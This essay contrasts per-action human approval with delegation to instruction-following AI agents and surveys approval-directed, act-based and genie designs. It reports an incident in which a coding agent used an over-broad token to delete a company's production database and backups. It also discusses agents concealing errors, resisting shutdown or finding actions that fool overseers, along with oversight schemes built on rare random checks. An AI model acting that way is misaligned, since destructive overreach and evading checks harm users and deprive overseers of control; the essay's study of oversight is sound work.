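# Confusing human approval of each action with delegation to instruction-following AI

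## Two ways to keep a person in charge of an AI agent

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do, but can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. An action is a single step that affects something outside the agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The principal is the person or group whose instructions the agent should follow.

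A person can stay in charge of an AI agent in two ways. Under per-action approval, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. Under delegation, the person states a task, and the agent chooses and takes actions without waiting for approval of each one. People call both arrangements "human in the loop", but they differ in how much human time they use and in which mistakes a person can stop, so an argument that is sound for one can be unsound for the other.

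### One job, run twice

In an invented example, the office manager of a small company tells an agent to "clear the old customer records out of the database". The manager is the principal. The job takes 600 actions. Many only read tables, count records or compare dates. Others make changes the company could reverse, and some delete records permanently.

Nobody has said what "old" means. It could cover customers who have bought nothing for two years, accounts that customers have closed, or entries that a newer duplicate has replaced. "Clear out" could mean deleting the records or moving them to an archive.

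Under per-action approval, the agent proposes each action and waits for the manager to read it and click "allow" before running it. At half a minute each, 600 of these decisions take five hours. Around action 200, the agent proposes its first deletion, which covers every customer without an order in the past two years. The manager notices that the batch includes people on five-year service contracts, who have had no reason to order anything, and refuses the deletion. The manager didn't have to define "old" in advance because the question came up about specific records before they were deleted. This only works if the manager is still reading the proposals after clicking "allow" about 200 times.

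Under delegation, the manager types the sentence and leaves the agent to work. The agent reads the tables, decides that "old" means two years, deletes the matching records and reports that the job is done. This saves the manager an afternoon if two years was the right reading. If it wasn't, the agent has deleted the service-contract customers from the database, and the manager finds out from the report or from an angry customer. A good agent would probably have asked what "old" meant before deleting anything, but delegation doesn't guarantee this, because the agent itself judges whether the question is worth asking.

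Something close to the bad outcome happened on April 24, 2026, to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science, in *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder said that a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Techzine, in *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, adds that the agent had been working in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing), hit a problem with credentials, and tried to fix it with an access token that had far broader permissions than its purpose required. The call deleted the data without a confirmation step.

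Much of this account relies on the founder's word, and Techzine faults the infrastructure as much as the agent because the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Unlike in the office manager's case, nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, so a more careful instruction about what to delete would not have helped, but a person who had to approve the deletion call could have stopped it.

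### What the agent is trying to do

Some terms in this debate describe an AI system's aims but are easy to mistake for descriptions of an arrangement for keeping a person in charge. The most common is "intent alignment". In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property "alignment" in that piece and gave it the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

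Christiano meant the definition to describe an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. Similarly, an agent that deletes the service-contract customers from the database because it sincerely mistook them for "old" ones is intent-aligned, even though the records are lost.

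Seth Herd, who writes about AI systems that follow instructions, uses the narrower term "personal intent alignment" for a system that serves the short-term wants of one person or a small group. He contrasts it with value alignment, in which the system's values are close enough to humanity's that people could let it act on them. An agent with personal intent alignment tries to remove whatever the manager means by "old records". A value-aligned agent might conclude that the customers' privacy requires removing more, and do so.

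Instruction-following AI is an AI system whose main aim is to do what its principal tells it, as the principal meant it. The term is close to Herd's. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd describes the idea through a claim a developer would honestly make, that its first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly capable as a person) "will be safe because it will do what we tell it to".

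None of these definitions specifies how often a person reviews the agent's actions. You can't infer an agent's motives from how much review it gets, or the reverse. An agent with excellent motives may need 600 approvals or none. The same is true of an agent secretly trying to copy the customer list to a competitor, though approvals matter much more in that case.

Under Christiano's definition, the AI decides whether to consult the person. He wrote that an aligned AI should decide whether to ask if H prefers apples or oranges by weighing how important the choice is to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. An aligned AI may also misjudge this and fail to ask when it should have. Two agents that are equally aligned in his sense could therefore behave differently, with one asking the office manager forty questions and the other asking none.

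### Three questions that separate the arrangements

To tell which arrangement someone is describing, it helps to ask who judges an action, whether that judgement comes before or after the action, and who decides when to consult a person.

| | Per-action approval | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges an action? | A person | The agent; a person may look at the results |
| Before or after it happens? | Before | The agent judges before, the person after, if at all |
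| Who decides when to consult a person? | Nobody has to: the rule covers every action | The agent, except where someone set conditions in advance |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where the process cannot produce its result unless the person contributes, from a switch, where the process runs by itself and the person can interrupt or redirect it. The paper cites a well-known scale of automation on which a gate and a switch are neighbouring levels. At one level, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

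The two approaches would look almost the same on an office manager's screen. One dialog box reads "delete these records?" and the other reads "deleting these records in 60 seconds", with a button to cancel. If the manager is at lunch and doesn't respond, the agent deletes the records only in the second case.

Discussions most often skip the question of who decides when to consult a person. *Agent-Native Applications*, a 2026 paper on software built around agents, separates checkpoints that a specification fixes before the agent starts from reviews that the coordinating software requests during the run, for instance because it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. Both pause an action so that a person can review it. But a standing rule to ask before any deletion applies however sure the agent is about what "old" means, whereas a review that depends on the agent's doubts will not happen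 when the agent has none.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Some writers define "in the loop" strictly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves it for a person who approves each decision. A person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Using these definitions consistently would prevent most of the confusion, but usage varies on all three questions.

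A "human in the loop" does not always judge an AI agent's actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback or labels from which a system learns, and may never judge a single action that the finished system takes. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, used the phrase even more broadly, to include the fact that chatbots need people to prompt them. By that standard, the office manager is in the loop from the moment of typing the instruction, even while at lunch.

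The phrase is also vague about when the person acts. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists apply it to a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. In that case, the recommendation stands unless the manager acts.

Definitions that sound alike can differ on who decides when to consult a person. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a human in the loop approves every *consequential* action before it runs, so someone or something must first decide which actions are consequential. The term "approver" can also mislead. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user and puts the "approver" at the fourth of five levels. At the fifth, the user has only activity logs and an emergency off switch. The agent consults the approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state, or meets a condition the user set beforehand.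 The other several hundred actions run without anyone's approval, so this "approver" mostly delegates.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that "human in the loop" is not a binary safeguard. A person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the work, interrupt it, inspect the result or investigate afterwards, and has different information in each role. Someone who approves the plan to "remove inactive customers" cannot see that one command contains the wrong date, while someone who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person learns of the action but has no control over it.

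The phrase "human in the loop" is easy to apply broadly because, as Baum and Laux's analysis shows, whether a person is a gate depends on which process one has in mind. In their example, a car cannot set its own destination but chooses its own route, so the driver is in the loop for the destination and on the loop for the route. Similarly, the office manager is a gate for the clean-up as a whole, which could not have started without the manager's instruction, but under delegation is not a gate for the deletion at action 200. Someone who says there was a human in the loop can therefore be telling the truth about the job while the listener draws a false conclusion about the deletion.

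### The confusion, in both directions

People sometimes credit delegation with the protection that approval of each action offers. Suppose the company assures its customers that a human is in the loop whenever an agent touches their data. The manager did give the instruction and could have stopped the run, but most customers would assume that someone looked at each deletion before it happened, and nobody did. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, finds the same error in official safeguards. They assume an agency can have both the productivity of automating analytical work and the safety of human judgement over that work, although it can achieve the promised automation only to the extent that it relaxes the oversight. That may be too strict for the database, where the manager could review only the deletions and still save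 most of the afternoon, but it is right about an agency that counts both the full saving and the full protection.

Per-action approval guarantees that a person had the chance to stop each action, but evidence is needed to show whether they seriously considered doing so. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without real judgement, has not become an overseer.

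The opposite mistake is to assume that delegation is as slow as approving each action. A critic hears that an AI will do what its principal tells it, pictures the manager working through 600 requests, and concludes that a rival system with no manager will always finish first. Loose wording encourages this mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a human in the loop "often impractical", in part because decisions can come too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. That is a good objection to any arrangement in which each decision waits for a person, but it has little force when a person sets the task and reads the report. The phrase "human in the loop" covers both arrangements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes them more carefully. It calls approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction", which overstates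 the case for a job of 600 actions, where approval would be tedious but possible. However, it limits the claim to approval and treats monitoring and later review as separate options.

This confusion is older than today's agents. In 2014, Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents, which act on a prediction of what an overseer would approve, but the name suggests a person clicking a button to approve each action. Instruction-following proposals made since 2023 invite the same misreading because they are presented as keeping a human in charge, and readers assume this means the human approves each action.

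Delegating to an instruction-following AI raises two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether delegation avoids the objection that human approval is too slow to compete. If it does, the second question is about safety, namely how many of the problems that per-action approval would have caught the principal will miss by choosing the faster method.

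## Older proposals: genies, act-based agents and approval-directed agents

The designs that people remember as keeping a "human in the loop" mostly date from 2014 and 2015, before any AI agent could do office work. Their proposers had in mind machines far more capable than any human, and wanted humans to direct them. Most of the designs, though, did not have a person approve each action. In some, a person gives orders and checks plans or results. In others, the AI judges every action by predicting what a person would think of it, usually while that person is absent.

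### Genies and task-directed AGI

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into "castes", which Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range goals. Bostrom thought it would be nice if a genie tried to follow its user's intentions and not just the exact words, which is close to what "instruction-following AI" means now.

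A genie works by delegation. The office manager chooses the command but has no say in the 600 actions that carry it out.

Bostrom suggested giving the manager more control by adding a preview, in which the genie describes what it will do before doing it. Grace doubted that this would help much in the worst cases. A genie has to summarise, so it will mention the details it suspects the user might mind. If it is wrong about what the user values and doesn't know where, it has no reason to bring up the detail that matters. A preview reading "delete 4,000 inactive customers" would include service contracts only if the agent already suspected that they were important.

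Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the genie into what he called a task-directed AGI. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, which was a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment, defines it as a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to finish with a bounded amount of effort. An order such as "cure cancer" still requires the AI to know that killing the patients doesn't count, but conveying that may be easier than conveying everything people value. Yudkowsky hoped this would reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One disadvantage, according to the page, is that a machine that does whatever its users order will tempt them for as long as they have it.

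People have a larger role here than Bostrom's genie strictly requires. The AI can ask its user questions before and during a task, though the page notes that to ask during a task, it must first recognise that a situation is ambiguous. In the discussion below the page, Yudkowsky described a fuller cycle, which starts with humans supplying a short-term objective. The AI makes a plan under a general rule to avoid unnecessary side effects, then describes the plan and its probable consequences for the humans to check. It then carries out the plan, and the humans review the results and make further requests. Because the humans check plans and results, the AI can still take the individual actions in between without approval.

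### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's approval-directed agent, also from 2014, resembles per-action approval because it judges every action. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the design through a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating *r*(*a*), from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each possible next action *a* if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*r*(*a*)].

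Suppose Arthur is doing the database job. At action 200 it could delete every customer without an order in two years, delete only those who also have no service contract, move them all to an archive, or stop and ask. Arthur estimates what the manager would say about each option after studying the files for a few hours. If the estimates are good, it keeps the customers with service contracts and carries on, and the manager never learns that the question came up.

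Christiano expected readers to wonder why Hugh would bother with an agent that does only what Hugh thinks best. His first answer was that Hugh "doesn't actually rate actions". He only takes part in a hypothetical rating process, so he can oversee many agents at once and spend his actual time on other things. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can also think about each decision for far longer than would be practical in reality, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also judge much smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, even if the program makes billions of these a second.

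Approval-directed agents and per-action approval therefore both rely on a judgement of each action, but only per-action approval requires the judge to be present. The two are easy to confuse because a manager whose approval decides every step ordinarily has to be in the room. Arthur also needs the manager's opinion of every step, but the manager doesn't have to be there.

A real person does have some part in the design. Christiano worked it out in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin and consults a human only if the coin comes up heads, which has a small probability, "say 0.001%". Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted, and the actual answer can arrive long after the decision. At 0.001%, there is about a 0.6% chance that the system consults the manager even once in a job with 600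 decisions, and even then the consultation might not stop anything.

The rare consultations are meant to give the predictor something real to predict, supply training data and keep the human in practice. Christiano thought one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. A weak system would need to ask more often, though many similar systems could share the answers. The same essay defines an ordinary "human-in-the-loop" system as one that does what a human tells it to, a definition a genie would meet.

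Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version that Christiano said programmers could "literally write today", though he expected it to perform poorly. One learning algorithm proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system simply takes it. In the other 1% of cases, a second algorithm decides whether to challenge the proposal, and the action goes ahead unless it does. If there is a challenge, the system notifies a human operator, who scores both the proposal and the challenge, and the first algorithm then has to propose something new. Both algorithms learn only from cases that receive a score, so they choose as if every case will be scored. In the database job, about six of the 600 actions would reach the second algorithm, and the manager would hear about, and be able to stop, only those it challenged.

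### Three ways to define approval

For Arthur to predict Hugh's approval, someone has to define "Hugh's approval". Christiano considered three cases, depending on what kind of AI the programmers have available.

In the easiest case, Arthur's designers have a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. They describe the situation in words: Hugh understands the circumstances, someone asks him to rate an action from 0 to 1, and he has a few hours to answer. The system predicts his rating for each possible action, and Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Replacing Hugh with a wiser overseer only requires changing the description. Such a system was a generous assumption in 2014, but this case is the closest to today's language models.

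At the opposite extreme, the programmers have a system that can assess only perfectly precise statements, such as whether a given algorithm returns a given output. They would then have to define "what Hugh would approve of on reflection" mathematically. Christiano had written such definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them.

The last case is a system that learns from labelled examples. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records what it observes next. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any past or present step, and Arthur updates its predictions when he does. Over time, Arthur learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will enter later. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. This version involves the real Hugh the most, but his ratings are optional and may come after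 the action, so Arthur doesn't wait for them.

How Hugh rates actions also matters, because Arthur is often unsure what rating Hugh would give. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect the size of the mistake. If he gives needless caution 0.995, for instance, and still gives 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, staying put has an expected rating of just over 0.995, so Arthur stays. Hugh could also rate crossing highly only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Christiano recommended doing both.

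An agent that is 99% sure what "old" means is in the same position before a permanent deletion. Whether it goes ahead depends on how much worse it expects the manager to rate a wrong deletion than an unnecessary delay. Christiano also advised that Arthur sometimes consult the real Hugh even when it is sure of the answer.

### What Hugh's abilities limit

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of each decision. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when it could find better ones. The office manager's agent might notice that half the database is redundant because of a design flaw the manager has never heard of, but it would propose a fix only if it expected the manager to see the point after a few hours' thought.

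Christiano thought he could raise this limit considerably. If Hugh judges how a chess program searches rather than which move it makes, many sound small judgements can add up to play far better than his own. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor himself. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds that Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. In its example, an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To reward the right choice, the overseer needs to know only which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the AI's evidence, not where it actually is. This makes judging an action much easier than judging a whole future. The essay leaves open whether a person with AI assistants could understand everything that a very capable system understands. If not, the limit would return.

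Christiano expected the design to make up for this limit by failing gracefully. In his example, Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially. An agent that predicts Hugh's ratings would then act halfheartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of his values, and people would soon notice the problem unless Hugh had approved of actions that hid it. An AI with a wrongly specified goal, by contrast, would have a reason to conceal the error, because correcting it would interfere with the goal. Christiano made a similar argument about shutdown. An approval-directed agent told to turn off might believe it could serve its user better by staying on, but it would still turn off if the user would rate that more highly. Researchers call this readiness to accept stopping and correction "corrigibility".

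This is a good reason to prefer a careless Arthur to a determined agent with the wrong goal, but it is less reassuring about the database. Christiano's argument assumes that people can notice a mistake and correct it. An agent that has learned to be as careless as its overseer could permanently delete the records of the service-contract customers before anyone notices, even though the company would still control the agent.

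### Act-based agents

Christiano later placed approval-directed agents in a wider class he called "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. In an essay on Arbital, he listed three kinds of learning system in this class: one takes the action its user would most approve of, one takes the action the user would tell it to take, and one takes the action the user would prefer it to take. All three serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next instead of pursuing a distant outcome.

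An act-based agent tries to serve its user's short-term preferences on reflection, which means taking the step the user would want now after a great deal of thought. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the next move its neural network immediately suggests, and its short-term preference on reflection is the next move it would choose after an enormous search.

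Such an agent can still take instructions. Christiano explained in a discussion on Arbital that if a user says "paint all the cars pink", the AI treats the sentence as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, considering both efficiency and large side effects. "Clear the old customer records out of the database" would likewise be strong evidence that the manager wants some records gone, but weak evidence about whether to delete those of customers on five-year contracts. From the outside, this could look exactly like delegation to an instruction-following AI, because the user gives one instruction and the agent takes hundreds of actions that nobody reviews.

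Christiano thought an act-based agent could tolerate small errors about what people want. Even a vague understanding of humans is enough to predict that they won't approve of the AI killing them. An agent whose model of the user is roughly right will also tend to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which leads to further corrections. He pictured the right behaviour surrounded by a "massive crater" of good enough behaviours that all eventually lead to the same place. A later essay, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives the example that these agents wouldn't lie to their supervisors because the supervisors wouldn't want them to, but warns that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

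The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano said that users would need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. It seemed fine to him if a person took days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds, and people could use other AI systems to help them or hand the job to someone they trusted. He wrote that the involvement of actual humans was not intended as "a very long-term solution" and needed to work at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

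According to a comment by Christiano under his essay, Yudkowsky objected that an AI learning to predict humans might conclude that they take and approve whatever actions maximise expected utility, under some definition of utility the AI has worked out. That definition would not quite match what people value, so in an unusual situation the highest-scoring action might kill the users, and the AI would still predict their approval. Christiano was "not impressed". He replied that a human would find this prediction comically bad, so the question was how hard it would be for an AI to notice that it was bad, or at least uncertain. In the same discussion, he argued that an AI that understands how people's words relate to their actions can infer from "I think X would be a catastrophic mistake" that the speaker won't do X.

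Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, raised a difficulty that this reply doesn't answer. He accepted that actions near the "good enough" ones might also be good if the AI chose from the range of things humans normally do. But an AI that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval can end up well outside that range, where nobody has checked the predictions. An agent may know that people don't want to die and still find an action that a predicted overseer would approve of by mistake. Christiano recognised a version of this problem. He suggested that overseers should also judge the agent's internal steps, so that they would already disapprove of an agent looking for ways to fool them. He thought his most important open question was probably whether anyone could build a capable agent that way without goal-directed behaviour emerging.

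Christiano thought it was an empirical question which of these problems an AI would find hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that experiments wouldn't settle it in time. A small model might seem to learn the concept perfectly only because the test problems were too similar to the training problems, and the flaw might not show until the system was powerful enough for a failure to be fatal.

### Replacing a genie's user with a prediction

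The two men argued directly about whether a human needs to be involved at all. Christiano proposed converting any genie that behaves safely with human involvement into a "pseudo-genie". Wherever the original would consult a person or give them a chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the person's response and acts on that. He claimed that this version would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would also have failed.

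Yudkowsky (2015) replied that this seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person who reaches the hundredth question has learned from answering the first 99. If those 99 were only simulated, the real person never saw them, and a prediction based on that person may miss what they would have learned. He also described how small errors could add up. Suppose a human would say something important in at least one of 100 rounds of commands. On any single round, the reasonable prediction is that the human won't say it. A system that makes this prediction every time will predict 100 silences, so the important point never comes up.

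The office manager's job shows how this could happen. A manager who has actually read 199 proposals has seen the customer tables and may remember the contracts when proposal 200 is the first deletion. To do as well, Arthur must predict the response of a manager who has also read those proposals, and must predict the one objection among hundreds of approvals. But the manager Arthur predicts can think about action 200 for hours without getting tired.

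Yudkowsky largely accepted the logic of the conversion. If a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, he thought, turning it into an acceptable pseudo-genie would take much less work than building the genie had. But he didn't expect most genies worth building to predict people that well. Getting a cautious AI to make a burrito seemed much easier to him than getting one to predict what humans would think of burrito-making AI and its long-term effects on society. Christiano also thought constant consultation would be impractical, but he didn't see how an AI could follow instructions safely without similarly good predictions about its user. An instruction to "do no harm" is useless to a system that can't tell what the user would count as harm. If he was right, an instruction-following AI also depends on predicted judgement, even when a real person types its orders.

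The vocabulary has misled specialists too. AI researcher Richard Ngo praised Bostrom's division into oracles, genies and sovereigns, and guessed that people avoided it mainly because "genie" sounds unacademic. When a reader pointed out that Bostrom's genie resembles an act-based agent, Ngo agreed but called "act-based agents" a "pretty bad name", because such agents may often perform many acts in a row. He thought the name had kept him from noticing that it referred to the concept he was looking for.

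## The objection that waiting for human approval costs too much

The cost objection is that AI which depends on human approval will lose to AI which does not. Its four premises don't all concern the same design.

1. The AI has to wait for a person before it acts. This is true of per-action approval by definition. It is mostly false of Christiano's approval-directed agent, which acts on a predicted rating, and a genie waits only between commands.
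2. The wait is long compared with the work. This could apply to any design that consults a person while it works. How long the wait is depends on how fast the agent works, how often it asks and how quickly the person answers.
3. A person has to see the point of each action, so some of the best actions never happen. This applies to per-action approval and also to the approval-directed agent.
4. Rivals without these handicaps will exist, and they will win. This is a claim about markets, wars and politics, and it needs its own evidence whichever design is under discussion.

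A critic can object to waiting for human approval because it makes an AI slow or because it makes the AI worse at its job. An answer to one objection may not answer the other.

### Delay and the ceiling on quality

In his Arbital essay on rarely consulted overseers, Christiano gave two drawbacks of human involvement, the expense of people's time and the delay while an agent waits for them to respond. Spending more money can cover the expense but can't eliminate the delay. A company can hire ten reviewers to clear a backlog, but each still needs half a minute to read a proposal.

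Some jobs leave no time for human approval. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of driverless vehicles, which must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and can't consult a human controller first. The office manager's database job has no such deadline, so if approval adds five hours, the company still gets the same clean database, only five hours later.

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo expect that once an AI makes better strategic decisions than people do, it will gain a speed advantage over more closely supervised rivals if it doesn't have to wait for human decisions. They already see this in high-frequency trading, though only to a limited extent, because trading algorithms choose from a narrow range of predefined actions.

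Requiring approval also limits the quality of the agent's work, and would do so even if the person answered instantly. Suppose the agent proposes to build an index on the customer table before it deletes anything, because the deletions will then take seconds instead of an hour. The manager has never heard of a database index, sees a command that seems unrelated to old records, and clicks "refuse". The deletions will now take an hour, even though the agent barely had to wait for an answer.

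The problem gets worse as the agent's skill exceeds the reviewer's. Tallinn and Ngo point out that experts in chess and Go already struggle to tell an AI's blunders from its brilliant moves. A reviewer who can't tell them apart can reject everything that looks strange and lose the brilliant moves, or approve it all and let the blunders through.

The ceiling is probably higher than the person's own ability, though, because people can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this argument in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), where he suggested that models trained to maximise human approval might come up with ideas no human would ever have had. He also warned that a model might learn to produce bad ideas that sound convincing. If the flaws show up quickly, people will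 notice that the model performs poorly, but if they take years to appear, training for approval will look more competitive than it is.

Faster review reduces delay, but it can further limit the AI to what the manager understands. If the manager spends five seconds on each proposal instead of thirty, review takes a sixth of the time, but five seconds isn't long enough to find out what a database index is. Predicted approval avoids this trade-off because the imagined overseer has hours to look it up.

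### Tools, agents and delegates

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a well-known version of this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which classify, predict and advise, while humans approve and carry out every action. Supporters hoped this would provide the benefits of very capable AI without the danger of AI that acts. Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools for two reasons.

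The more familiar reason is economic: customers will prefer a system that can act, because it will do so better than one that has to pass its advice to a person. Gwern also argued that agents will be better at thinking. The methods that teach an AI to choose actions in the world can also help it choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, when to consult an outside database and how to improve its own design. An AI that can't make these choices would therefore fall behind even at prediction, which was supposed to be the tool's speciality.

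The argument about acting applies to per-action approval, but with less force than to tools. Gwern was criticizing an arrangement in which people also carry out the actions, so the office manager would have to type each database command by hand. Under per-action approval, the manager only clicks "allow". The argument about thinking applies only if the person must also approve the AI's internal choices. A rule that covers only actions with outside effects, such as commands and messages, lets the agent decide what to compute and for how long.

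Neither argument counts against delegation itself. An AI that receives one sentence from the manager and then takes 600 actions unaided is an agent in Gwern's sense. If Gwern is right that agents beat tools, that is a reason to expect people to delegate. It doesn't settle whether an AI that follows instructions would lose to one with its own goals.

Tallinn and Ngo argue for supervised delegation, an alternative to both tools and fully autonomous AI. A delegate AI makes decisions and carries them out without human intervention, as an autonomous AI would, but it acts only when someone has given it a task, and it has no lasting goals outside that task. It uses context to work out the task's scope, as a human assistant would, and doesn't act when its principal explicitly tells it not to.

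Tallinn and Ngo use "supervised" to mean that people continuously monitor and evaluate what delegates do, and that developers use those evaluations to train later versions. The word could easily mislead readers because it sounds like approval of each action, but none of this requires the delegate to stop and wait. Users might report that an AI misunderstood them, or that it did something useful nobody had asked for. Tallinn and Ngo think this feedback could be very informative even if users explicitly evaluate only a small fraction of the AI's behaviour.

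Tallinn and Ngo accept that a delegate won't take beneficial actions outside the scope of its task or actively stop its user from making a series of bad choices, while a fully autonomous rival might do both. They regard these limits as advantages because the limits give developers a clear place to stop before full autonomy. They also question whether a race to full autonomy is inevitable. Citing Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, they note that AI races are partly driven by the belief that a race is under way, so a credible alternative could weaken the competition that the objection assumes.

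### Wei Dai's challenge to act-based agents

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI safety, raised this objection with Christiano in an online discussion of act-based agents. Dai agreed that these agents seemed to need fewer confident answers to philosophical questions than other designs. But he mainly worried that they would have to compete with fully autonomous AGIs, ultimately over who colonises the universe. Those rivals might have a different design, or they might be act-based agents whose careless owners had let them become autonomous.

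Dai expected dependence on humans to be a significant weakness in at least one area that would matter in this competition. The possible areas he listed included speed, efficiency, creativity, several kinds of warfare, cooperation, self-improvement and space travel. Even if act-based agents were safe, he wasn't optimistic that their side would win in the long run. He preferred AI that could correct its philosophical errors on its own, as humans do, but he called that a long shot too.

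Christiano replied that he didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage to one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). He did see a disadvantage for an agent that learns by imitating people, because it does only what a person would have done, while an approval-directed agent can go beyond that.

Christiano thought the ideal way to limit the human time needed was to prepare the feedback in advance, so that the agent wouldn't need any while it worked. He didn't know whether this was possible but found it at least plausible. He also wasn't sure it was necessary, "as long as we can tolerate very modest (<1%) overhead from oversight".

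An overhead of 1% is a good answer to the worry about general speed. If oversight made one AI economy grow 1% more slowly than a rival economy, the slower one would be only about 7% smaller by the time the rival had doubled ten times. Christiano guessed in the same discussion that five to ten doublings would correspond to 200 years of "subjective time", measured by humanity's current pace of thinking. A 7% gap after that long matters only in a contest where a slightly larger side takes everything.

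The low-overhead argument is weaker against other items on Dai's list. Creativity depends on the best work a system can produce, which low overhead doesn't improve. In warfare, a single delay can decide the outcome even if the average delay is small. A cyber defence that consults a person once in 10,000 decisions has a tiny overhead, but it loses if that one decision comes in the middle of an attack. Dai's argument also requires dependence on humans to be a serious weakness in only one crucial area, whereas Christiano's requires it to be tolerable in all of them.

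### Paying for approval in training or in use

Hubinger's overview distinguishes two meanings of "competitive" that help clarify Christiano's reply. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the resulting AI can fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill.

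An agent performs worse if a person must approve each action while it works. Christiano proposed that people prepare feedback in advance, which slows training instead. This could save a lot of time, because a developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, whereas the time spent on approvals during use grows with every job.

Moving the cost to training doesn't guarantee that training stays affordable. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano acknowledged that the cost of human feedback might be a long-term obstacle to approaches that need a lot of it. Developers can reuse example answers written by people to train many systems, but ratings of a particular system's answers are specific to that system and go out of date as its answers change during training. Christiano suggested training a second model to predict the ratings and reserving human feedback for the cases from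 which the system would learn most.

Advance feedback also covers only the situations that people thought to include. Ratings from a thousand earlier database clean-ups might teach an agent how to handle duplicate entries but not five-year service contracts. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano discussed this as a familiar problem in machine learning, where the world changes after the data is collected and some patterns in the data are coincidences. His solution was to continue the rare random checks while the system is in use, and to pick each case only after the system has made its decision. Since the system can't predict which cases a person will check, the checked cases can't differ noticeably from the rest. This is a strong guarantee, but it requires people to keep giving feedback while the system works.

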